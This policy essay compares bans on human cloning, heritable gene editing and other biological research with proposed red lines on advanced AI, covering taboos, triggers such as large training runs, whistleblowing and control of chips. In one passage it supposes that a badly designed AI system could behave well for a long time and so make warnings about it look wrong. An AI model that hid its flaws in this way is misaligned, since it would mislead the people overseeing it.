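Danger to the child is one reason no cloned birth has been confirmed. A survey of cloned cattle cited by The New Atlantis found that the share with defects ranged from 0% to 100% across studies, with a median of 44%. In mice and pigs the share was typically 10% or less. Zavos was undeterred and said that scientists had minimised many of the problems, but the risk of defects gave nearly everyone else a reason to refuse, whatever their views on embryos or human dignity.

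That refusal came early. In 1997 a US bioethics commission asked private firms and clinicians to observe the government's funding moratorium voluntarily, and asked professional societies to declare any attempt to clone a child irresponsible and unethical. In *A Rush to Caution*, Epstein (1998) considered a legal ban premature and preferred "watchful waiting". He expected the safety objection to disappear soon, which was wrong at least for primates. But no cloned children have been found in places without a law against cloning, which gives some support to his view that legislators could have waited.

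Scientists also had a selfish reason to condemn reproductive cloning. They wanted to keep research cloning legal. The Center for Public Integrity describes a coalition of researchers, biotechnology companies and patients' groups that denounced reproductive cloning while resisting any limit on research cloning. According to Weiss, the biotechnology industry's trade body and the fertility doctors' society were the only vocal supporters of the FDA's disputed claim to authority. They preferred FDA oversight to whatever Congress might pass.

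Scientists' refusal to clone a child fits the whole record better than any other single explanation. The skilled teams in Oregon, Seoul and Shanghai showed no interest in making a child. Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid wanted to make one, but they worked in secret, without the large teams, the thousand practice eggs or the criticism from colleagues that success seems to require. One able scientist could change this by deciding to try, as happened with gene editing in 2018, when He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. His method was much easier than cloning, so it is hard to credit the taboo alone for the lack of a confirmed cloned birth.

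Demand is hard to measure because most figures come from people selling the service. Boisselier claimed thousands of requests. Zavos claimed just over 100, at a price of $45,000 to $75,000. Even if every one of his enquirers had paid, that market would have been worth about $7.5 million at most. Clonaid said no couple had paid it for cloning. The developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense” keep us from making human clones?*, sees no good reason to clone anyone, since a copy of a dead child would be a different person and would only worsen the grief. Most infertile couples can also use donated eggs or sperm. So there were willing buyers, but apparently too few to attract a serious company.

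Finally, stem-cell researchers no longer needed cloned embryos once they could reprogram ordinary body cells into stem cells. Scientists first reported these induced pluripotent stem cells in 2006, and most laboratories switched to them. Stanford law professor Henry Greely notes in *‘A real mystery’* (2020) that this competition cast doubt on the value of cloned embryos for research. This can't explain why nobody cloned a child before 2006, and the new cells gave would-be parents no substitute for cloning. The switch affected reproductive cloning indirectly, because fewer laboratories kept practising the early steps that a cloning clinic would need. Some continued, including a South Korean team that was still making stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2020 (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*).

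### Places with a ban and places without one

The lack of confirmed cloned children in places without a ban suggests that legal prohibition is not the main cause of restraint. Greely points out that many countries never banned reproductive cloning, and is puzzled that nobody there has announced an effort in recent years. The American states offer a closer comparison, because they share a medical profession and a national market. The New Atlantis' *Appendix*, a 2015 survey, does not include Kentucky, where Zavos had a clinic, or Texas among the states that clearly ban reproductive cloning. Texas also has a company that clones horses commercially, ViaGen, whose work on an endangered species appears in *Endangered Przewalski’s Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells*. No birth of a human clone has been confirmed in either state, or in any state with a ban.

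This comparison suggests that restraint does not require a local statute. It provides very little evidence of how much the statutes helped, because both groups had zero confirmed births. The technique was so poor and the attempts so few that the expected number of births was below one everywhere, so even a very effective law would have made no visible difference.

The FDA claimed authority over human cloning even in states that had no statute against it, and Boisselier deferred to that claim for a time. Professional norms also affect doctors in countries with no ban, because they still want to publish abroad, attend conferences and recruit colleagues who have careers to protect. A secret birth would be missing from the count whether or not it happened in a place with a ban.

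Some evidence suggests that law affected where people tried to clone humans. Zavos apparently did not use his Kentucky clinic for cloning, and his patients came from Britain and the United States, among other places. A ban that sends a cloner abroad raises his costs and deprives him of good staff. That matters a lot when the procedure fails nearly every time, but a trip abroad would be a minor inconvenience once it works reliably.

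### Cloning as a precedent for AI

No cloned human birth has been confirmed in the nearly thirty years since cloning became feasible in mammals, even though people with money asked for it and some doctors were willing to provide it. The UN failed to agree on a treaty, and no international police force inspected fertility clinics. Supporters of a halt to advanced AI see this as reason to hope that a strong taboo might stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, without a world government to enforce it. They argue that if building such a system seemed as disreputable as cloning a baby, most of the talent and money would go elsewhere.

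The argument works only if human cloning was feasible all that time, and it was not. Restraint counts only from 2018 at the earliest. The record is still respectable, but it covers at most eight years, and the method remains unpleasant enough to put off most surrogates.

Governments and companies also have a stronger incentive to break a ban on advanced AI than a ban on human cloning, and a greater fear that a rival will break it first. No large company ever tried to clone people, but some of the world's richest companies are competing to build more capable AI. A government that cloned its best general would wait decades for the clone to grow up, and would then have an ordinary person with the general's genes. Much better AI might give a government or company a military or commercial lead within months.

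A cloning ban can also remain useful after some violations. Cloning one child would wrong that child and the women involved, but the ban would still protect everybody else. If a dangerous AI system could harm millions of people, a rule that 99 companies obeyed and one broke might be worthless. Copying increases the danger, since anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, whereas each clone needs another egg, womb and nine months of pregnancy.

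The last big difference is that a cloned child would be easier to detect than a copied AI model, though people sometimes overstate this. Comparing two DNA samples would show whether a child is a clone, while a copied model can sit unnoticed on a server. But investigators would have to find the child first, and a cloned child whose parents said nothing would look like any other. Boisselier prevented the tests by withholding the family's name.

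People who think a taboo on AI is possible have replies to most of this, and the strongest concerns incentives. A military or commercial lead is attractive only to someone who expects to survive and control the system. If governments and executives came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including them, they would no longer see building it as a way to win. Cloning never gave people such a strong reason for restraint, so fear of AI might offset the greater temptation to build it.

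They also answer the objection that a ban would have to cover products people like, because AI runs on the same chips as video games. At first, governments would need to control only very large concentrations of chips, an idea behind proposed treaties to cap computing power. Ordinary users might not notice for years. The public is not disgusted by chatbots, but attitudes can change, as they did toward eugenics, which was respectable in many countries until the Nazis' crimes discredited it.

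The example of eugenics is less reassuring than intended, since it took mass murder to change those attitudes. The reply about extinction also depends on nearly everyone who could build the system sharing the belief, and holding it about their own system as well as their rivals'. Opponents of cloning could point to the losses in the Dolly experiment, but no animal experiment can provide similar evidence about human extinction from AI. A badly designed AI system might also behave well for a long time and seem to disprove the warnings.

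Restraint on cloning worked because the people with the skill to clone a human were not the ones who wanted to. The larger difficulty for AI is that the people with the skill are mostly trying to build more capable systems. A taboo would have to change their minds, which is much harder than keeping a would-be cloner like Severino Antinori out of a good laboratory. The scientists who gave up reproductive cloning to protect their stem-cell research may be a better model. An AI company might similarly accept a ban on a narrow class of systems if it believed that resisting would put the rest of its business at risk.

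### Triggers and enforcement

An AI rule needs a way to discover violations that the violator doesn't publicize. FDA officials wrote to Boisselier and Zavos because both had announced their plans in the press or online. A company that trained a forbidden model for its own use would have no reason to announce it. Governments would need inspections, compulsory reporting or protected whistleblowers, which the cloning ban mostly lacked.

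The trigger should come early enough that a failed or unfinished attempt counts, as it does under the European Protocol. Waiting for proof of harm from AI would be like waiting for a cloned birth before enforcing the cloning ban. This suggests using a trigger that inspectors can observe before a dangerous model exists, such as the start of a very large training run, even though most such runs are harmless.

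Jurisdiction needs as much attention as the prohibition. Neither the Florida judge nor the FDA had authority outside the United States, and Zavos apparently chose a country where his work was legal. A state could reduce this problem by making it a crime for its citizens and companies to cross the red line anywhere in the world, and by controlling exports of the equipment they would need. Professional bodies also have power over doctors, even without a cloning statute, because they can revoke medical licences. AI engineers need no licence, so a regulator would need another source of leverage, perhaps control over access to chips and data centres.

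Technical obstacles gave governments more than twenty years after Dolly to write laws before anyone could clone a monkey, let alone a person. Governments had not planned for this extra time, and several wasted it. Anyone drafting an AI red line would have to create that time deliberately, by setting the trigger while the forbidden system is still hard to build.

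## Heritable genome editing: a prohibition broken in 2018

Cloning a person was so difficult that for two decades hardly anyone could really test the ban. The ban on heritable genome editing was broken about six years after a suitable tool appeared. In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna's laboratory in Berkeley published the first paper showing how CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, could work as a versatile gene editor. In October 2018 a woman in China gave birth to twin girls from embryos that the biophysicist He Jiankui had edited with CRISPR. Chinese rules forbade this, and dozens of people outside his team knew or suspected what he was doing.

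### The limit before 2018

Gene editing changes the DNA of a living cell at a chosen place. Doctors can edit a patient's body cells, for instance blood cells to treat sickle-cell anaemia, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes an embryo's DNA. This alters the cells of the child who grows from it, including those that make eggs or sperm, so the child can pass the change on. The editing tool may cut the DNA in the wrong place or change only some of the embryo's cells. These mistakes can also be inherited, and the person who lives with the result never agreed to the risk.

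The New York Review of Books (2019) called germline editing the "agreed-upon red line" of CRISPR. Scientists drew that line in 2015, after Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos, which were not viable. The technical barrier was low. MIT Technology Review wrote in *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018), "It could have been anyone. It was so easy."

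In December 2015 the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee encouraged laboratory research on edited embryos, provided that nobody used them to start a pregnancy, and wanted the limit on clinical use revisited regularly.

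A pregnancy is a clear trigger, but the committee named nobody to judge whether its two conditions had been met and had no power over anyone who ignored them. In February 2017 another committee of the US academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague".

Congress gave the American limit legal force through a clause attached to the spending act for 2016. This rider prohibits the FDA from reviewing applications for trials with heritably edited embryos. Congress adopted it largely in response to the first Chinese embryo study, according to an interview with a legal scholar on the blog of Scholastica, a journal-publishing company. An ordinary drug trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. The rider requires the agency to treat applications for embryo-editing trials as never received,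 so the 30 days never start.

This is easy to enforce, since no official has to prove that an experiment is dangerous. But the rider affects only people who apply. In Stanford Law School's *The First Gene-edited Babies*, Henry Greely said he would expect federal criminal charges if someone went ahead without applying. He added that such a case might raise the question of whether an edited embryo is legally a drug. The FDA's claim to authority over cloning has much the same weakness. Congress also has to renew the rider with each year's spending law, so the ban could lapse through neglect.

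China's health ministry had prohibited editing human embryos for reproduction since 2003, according to a CBS report in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. The ministry's rules carried no criminal penalty.

### What He Jiankui did

The fullest account of the experiment is Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019). He Jiankui, who worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the husband had HIV. He planned to disable the CCR5 gene in their embryos, which produces a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. The father's infection posed little danger to the embryo, since clinics can reliably wash the virus out of sperm. The edit was meant to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, but there are much safer ways to avoid infection.

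In January 2017 He Jiankui attended a small meeting in Berkeley on the ethics of gene editing. He told the audience that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems "would be extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to create such people. The application carried seven signatures, but after the scandal the hospital denied that its ethics committee had met and said it suspected forgery. The court that tried him found that his team had forged ethical review materials, according to Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*.

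Eight couples enrolled. The first attempt to transfer an edited embryo failed, but by April 2018 another woman was pregnant with the twins. According to He Jiankui's own data, one of the girls had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene, so she was exposed to the risks of editing without being protected from HIV. A second pregnancy was under way when the news broke, and it led to the birth of a third child.

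### Why nobody reported it

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening. In *Recent Human Germline Editing News*, the Center for Genetics and Society counted at least eight American scientists who knew well in advance, as did the editors of Nature.

Several of the scientists had objected in private. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped write the US academies' 2017 report, spent up to 45 minutes explaining to He Jiankui why the plan was wrong. Porteus "left it at that, assuming that I had dissuaded him", but the trial was already under way. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, said he discouraged the experiment and urged his former student to get proper ethical and regulatory approval when he persisted. When Quake heard of the pregnancy, he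 wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" The Nobel laureate Craig Mello objected that the edit met no real medical need, and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to He Jiankui's biotechnology company, as Choi and Marchione (2019) reported in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*.

*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some of the scientists who kept quiet about He Jiankui's work later said they had been unsure of his intentions. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) adds less flattering reasons. Scientists share unpublished work expecting colleagues to keep it secret, and an informer risks a lawsuit and a reputation as a snitch. Porteus considered telling someone but did not know where to go. A professor who suspects a colleague at the same university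 can speak to the dean, but Greely doubts that a Stanford professor would know whom to contact at a university in Shenzhen.

Porteus's silence is well explained by the lack of anywhere to report. That explains less about the silence of the people who learned of the pregnancy in April, because by then He Jiankui's intentions were no longer in doubt. A report then would have come too late to prevent the editing of the twins' embryos, but it might have prevented the second pregnancy.

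Engineers at an AI company would probably also be the first to learn of a forbidden training run. Their knowledge would be of little use to a regulator unless they had an office to report to, protection from lawsuits, and a rule clear enough for them to be sure the company had broken it.

### How it came out

He Jiankui planned to announce the births himself in a journal article, a month or two after a second international summit in Hong Kong in November 2018. But he had posted descriptions of the project in an official Chinese clinical trial registry without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found them and published the story the day before the summit opened, when the twins were about a month old.

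So the only check that worked was a journalist reading a form that He Jiankui had filled in. Like the people who claimed to have cloned a child, he wanted credit. A scientist working only for a paying client might have stayed hidden for years.

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that he had pleaded guilty. He was also banned for life from reproductive medicine, according to MIT Technology Review. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

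Prosecutors charged the three men with illegal medical practice because no law made the experiment itself a crime. The court stressed that none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. A licensed fertility doctor who had done the same thing might have had a defence.

Greely had wanted colleagues, journals and funders to shun He Jiankui, so that ambitious scientists would see such an experiment only as "a suicidal career move". Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. The punishment probably helped, although the poor results also gave other scientists a reason to hold back.

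The public learned far less about how the oversight had failed. His university called for an independent international inquiry, but none had taken place by August 2019, when Science published its account. That December, Chinese censors were still removing social media posts in which people asked what had happened to the twins, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

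### What was missing, and what governments have added

In 2018, China had two of the five parts of a red line, a prohibition and a clear trigger. Its only verification was a hospital committee whose approval could apparently be forged, and its rules set no consequence for this offence. It also had no safety margin, because laboratories could legally edit embryos and only an ordinary fertility procedure separated that research from the forbidden pregnancy.

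China addressed the penalties first. An amendment to its criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison and especially serious ones up to seven. The offence applies to anyone, with or without a medical licence. The amendment does not help officials discover a secret implantation, and its three-year maximum for serious cases is no longer than the sentence He Jiankui received under the old law.

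Japan had a similar gap, a prohibition without sanctions, and passed a law to close it in July 2026. The law provides for up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, for implanting an edited embryo, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. The penalties take effect on 24 July 2027, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*.

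The Japanese law also regulates the research that comes before a pregnancy. Scientists who want to edit embryos in the laboratory must send the government their plans and wait 60 days before starting, and the government can order them to change or stop the work. Officials will therefore have a list of the laboratories that would only need to start a pregnancy to cross the red line. Scientists could still lie about their plans, but editing an embryo without filing a plan would itself break the law, and inspectors could act before anyone was pregnant.

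International responses have been weaker. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee after the scandal and in 2019 began a registry of human genome editing trials. In 2021 the committee recommended a confidential channel for reporting illegal or unethical experiments. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) had argued for such a channel in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, noting that many people in several countries had known about the Chinese experiment.

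The reporting channel addresses Porteus's problem directly. The registry is less useful against a determined offender, because it depends on researchers entering their own trials. It could still deter someone who wants scientific recognition, if journals refused to publish unregistered work. The WHO can't punish anyone, so the effect of a report depends on how the government that receives it responds.

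### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019 Eric Lander, a leading American geneticist, and 17 co-authors called in Nature for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They suggested that countries commit to allowing none for perhaps five years. A country could then permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established broad agreement at home.

Greely thought this would add nothing substantial. Scientists had already said that nobody should edit babies until certain conditions were met, which amounted to a moratorium, and the work was already illegal in the United States, Britain and most of Europe. He called the demand partly "political theater" and wished its supporters luck if they wanted an enforceable treaty. Alta Charo, a law professor and bioethicist who had worked on the 2017 report, doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui.

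She is probably right about him, since he had himself called the experiment irresponsible before starting it. But Greely, in equating the two kinds of limit, overlooks who decides when the limit ends. A scientist can persuade himself that conditions have been met. At a dinner in Hong Kong, Charo asked He Jiankui whether he understood the principles in the 2017 report and a similar British one. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he said. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, note that he cited the 2017 report in support of his work. Richard Hynes, one of the report's authors, replied that it was "straining the facts" to read it as permitting what he did.

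A fixed-term moratorium might have made more difference to the people He Jiankui confided in. Quake's advice to seek proper approval makes sense only if approval could have made the experiment acceptable. Under a moratorium, those colleagues would have known that no ethics committee could authorise the experiment, and that a signed form did not show it was permitted.

The conditions also shifted. In 2015 the summit's organisers had required both safety and broad societal consensus. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment, but in the same statement they called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials and did not repeat the demand for consensus. Greely, who objected to the word "moratorium", also objected to this omission because he feared the public would conclude that scientists meant to make the decision themselves.

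A five-year moratorium adopted in 2019 would have expired in 2024 with the same dispute unresolved. In May 2025 professional and industry bodies, among them the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium. Many of their members develop treatments that edit patients' own cells, and another scandal over gene-edited babies could damage that work. Stem-cell researchers had a similar motive for condemning reproductive cloning.

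### Companies that want the line moved

The main pressure on the limit now comes from start-ups that work openly. Press reports in 2025 named Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as companies that wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders quarrelled, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Undark also describes a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 where investors, scientists and would-be parents discussed engineering healthier and more intelligent children. The venue is a base for the community around LessWrong, an online forum known for concern about AI risks, so worrying about AI evidently does not make people cautious about embryo editing.

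Origin's laboratory in New York takes stem cells from donated embryos and tests which editing tools can safely correct inherited diseases, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). This is legal because it involves no pregnancy. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to drop the rider, which was still blocking trials in September 2026. She had a personal connection with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but says he has no part in the company. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, does not believe such companies are interested only in disease, and thinks their real business is "baby improvement" under another name.

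Their scientific case has become stronger. Conventional CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can destroy a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using it in early human embryos without detecting any chromosomal damage, according to *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026). The team called clinical use "premature". But if the results hold up, the first condition set in 2015 could eventually be met, and the prohibition would then rest on the second, which nobody knows how to measure.

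A company that fails to persuade Congress could go abroad. In 2017, He Jiankui looked for investors in a "genetic medical tourism" business in China or Thailand. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. According to Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, about 70 countries forbid pregnancies with edited embryos, so more than half the world's countries have no clear ban.

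In some countries, lawyers disagree about whether heritable editing is legal. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for it, which critics took as permission. Others replied that the country's National Health Act already forbids it. The Act's relevant section prohibits manipulating an embryo's genetic material "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being", and it is unclear whether this covers editing for other purposes.

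Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" next. Going abroad did little to help the would-be cloners, because their method nearly always failed wherever they tried it. A crude version of embryo editing has already produced three living children, so a clinic in a permissive country would have a much better chance of success.

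## Recombinant DNA and the 14-day embryo limit: restrictions built to be revised

The organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit wanted their limit revisited regularly but assigned nobody to do it. Two other restrictions in biology did have someone who could change them. American health officials relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than biologists had feared. Britain forbids scientists to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, but its regulator wants a later limit, mainly because research beyond that point has become possible and looks useful.

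### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus that carries tumour genes to a few genes from the bacterium E. coli. Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, worried that such molecules might get into living E. coli, which is common in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that Berg had not planned to put the molecules into living bacteria, but stopped the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. Many of the people handling viruses by then were biochemists like him, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

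By the summer of 1973 other scientists had put an antibiotic-resistance gene into E. coli on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was building plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for care in joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

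The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They set no end date, but asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. They had no inspectors and threatened no penalty. Berg and Singer (1995) nevertheless report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the pause. Both helped to organise the response, so they are not neutral, but their claim is believable because few laboratories could yet do the experiments and a meeting to decide what came next was only seven months away.

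### Containment in place of prohibition

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They had hardly any data. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) reports that James Watson, who had signed the letter but now wanted everyone to get on with their work, heckled that they could not even measure the risks. Cobb, a historian of genetics, thinks the participants accepted restrictions because they feared the government would otherwise impose harsher ones.

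Participants at the Asilomar conference ended the pause for most experiments and replaced it with a scale of containment levels. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) says that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
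| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, laboratory staff only, cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining harmless DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened host bacteria | Cloning random pieces of DNA from mammals |
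| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts | Extending the drug resistance of a virulent human pathogen |
| Too high for existing containment | Defer the experiment | Cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

The meeting's most hopeful result was the idea of a weakened host, a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory. Airtight rooms depend on people following procedure, but such a bacterium is much less dangerous even when someone makes a mistake.

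In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the scale into guidelines. These were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical level from P1 to P4 and a biological level from EK1 to EK3. EK1 required the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 required strains so disabled that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required scientists to verify this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

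Even if only one in 100 million bacteria survived, a spill of a litre of dense culture, which holds roughly a trillion, could leave about 10,000 alive. The guidelines therefore combined the two kinds of barrier. Several AI companies have since adopted a similar principle, requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models.

### Who had to obey

The guidelines were not law, but the NIH could enforce them by withdrawing grants, which was a serious threat because it paid for most of the research. It withdrew research grants from Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who in 1980 put recombinant DNA into patients in Italy and Israel without the approval he needed. Scientists who depended on American grants could not avoid the NIH by going abroad, as the would-be cloners had avoided the FDA.

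Private companies had no grants to lose, but most of industry chose to comply anyway, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have extended the rules to everyone, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. Congress also took no action on a later bill that would only have required private laboratories to tell the government what they were doing. Johnson reports that some states and towns passed their own rules, but the National Library of Medicine's history says that no legal controls were enacted at any level.

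Voluntary compliance cost companies little and reduced the risk that Congress would impose the stricter rules it was considering. The existing rules became much lighter within a few years, so nobody learned whether companies would have obeyed strict ones once they could make a lot of money by breaking them.

### Why the rules were relaxed

Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. He blames the molecular biologists who drafted them for not consulting enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. He also blames his own agency, which had promised frequent revision without setting a procedure for it. The rules stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

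During that time opponents of the research sued the NIH. In one case they tried to block the agency's planned study to measure the risk, so a victory would have kept the restrictions in place without a test of whether they were needed. The court refused to block the study in March 1978. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin's team then put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into disabled E. coli and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not catch the virus.

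The team published these results in 1979, after the first relaxation took effect that January. So officials initially relied on what experts already knew about K-12 and on a 1977 workshop of specialists. The officials were right, but they had less direct evidence than later accounts suggest.

The 1979 rules exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. They also added the missing procedure for revising the rules. Anyone could propose a change, and the NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met. The committee debated it in public, and then the NIH director decided. The government added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

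The NIH relaxed the code further in July 1981 by exempting work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies. That spring, two members of the committee had proposed making the whole code voluntary, but the version adopted in April 1982 remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Most of these took place after the NIH had relaxed its rules, so they confirm that decision in hindsight but could not have justified it at the time. We can learn little from this success about how the system would have coped with a real danger, because the biologists never had to give up anything for long.

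### What the scientists left off the agenda

Critics of Asilomar object that its organisers discussed only accidents. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, wrote that they dealt with "the means, not the ends". In a message quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers had to exclude future military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting existed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls.

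Berg and Singer reply that the choice was deliberate, partly because the meeting was short and uses such as altering human genes were still speculative. Even people who regretted the omission recognised that it had helped. Twenty-five years later, one of the four non-scientists at Asilomar brought back many of the participants, who agreed that the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers narrowed the questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

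The reply is convincing about human gene editing, which was decades away, but weaker about weapons. The participants apparently thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had settled that issue, and the NIH committee gave the same reason in 1982 when it declined to add a ban on weapons to its guidelines. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme. According to Cobb, the Soviet delegates at Asilomar were involved in it. Still, a debate in California would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, and American funding rules did not apply to it.

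Money was probably the more damaging omission. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

People now remember Asilomar for self-regulation. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) considers this a more important legacy than any of the specific rules. Berg himself did not think the model would work for everything. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), he argued that a similar meeting on embryo research would end in acrimony because people disagree about the ethics and religious implications of that research as well as its risks.

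### Why 14 days

In 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report accepted that an embryo develops continuously, so biology alone could not identify a stage at which research must stop. But the committee thought the public would not tolerate any research without a precise limit, and it proposed 14 days. Warnock later defended using a number of days by pointing out that everyone can count to fourteen, and such a limit is also easy to check.

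The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a groove that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body's main axis will form. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to say that a single individual exists. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Three of the committee's 16 members wanted no research on embryos at all.

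Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. No licence can authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in a freezer, even if the embryo is developing slowly and has no streak yet.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses each research project for up to three years and inspects the laboratory. Before granting a licence, it must be satisfied that the work needs human embryos. Anyone who keeps an embryo beyond the 14-day limit faces up to ten years in prison. In 2016 the HFEA licensed Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in donated embryos. Wiener Zeitung's *Embryonen-Manipulation erlaubt* reports that the experiments were to last seven days, that no embryo could be placed in a womb, and that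 Niakan still needed an ethics committee's approval.

This red line is much more complete than the 2015 statement on gene editing. It has a prohibition, a trigger that anyone can check by counting days, inspectors and a criminal penalty. The inspectors also know where to look, because working without a licence is itself a crime.

### When the limit began to matter

For a quarter of a century, the law banned growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, which nobody could do. The embryos generally died within about nine days. In May 2016 two teams, one led from Cambridge and the other from the Rockefeller University in New York, reported that they had kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and had stopped because of the limit.

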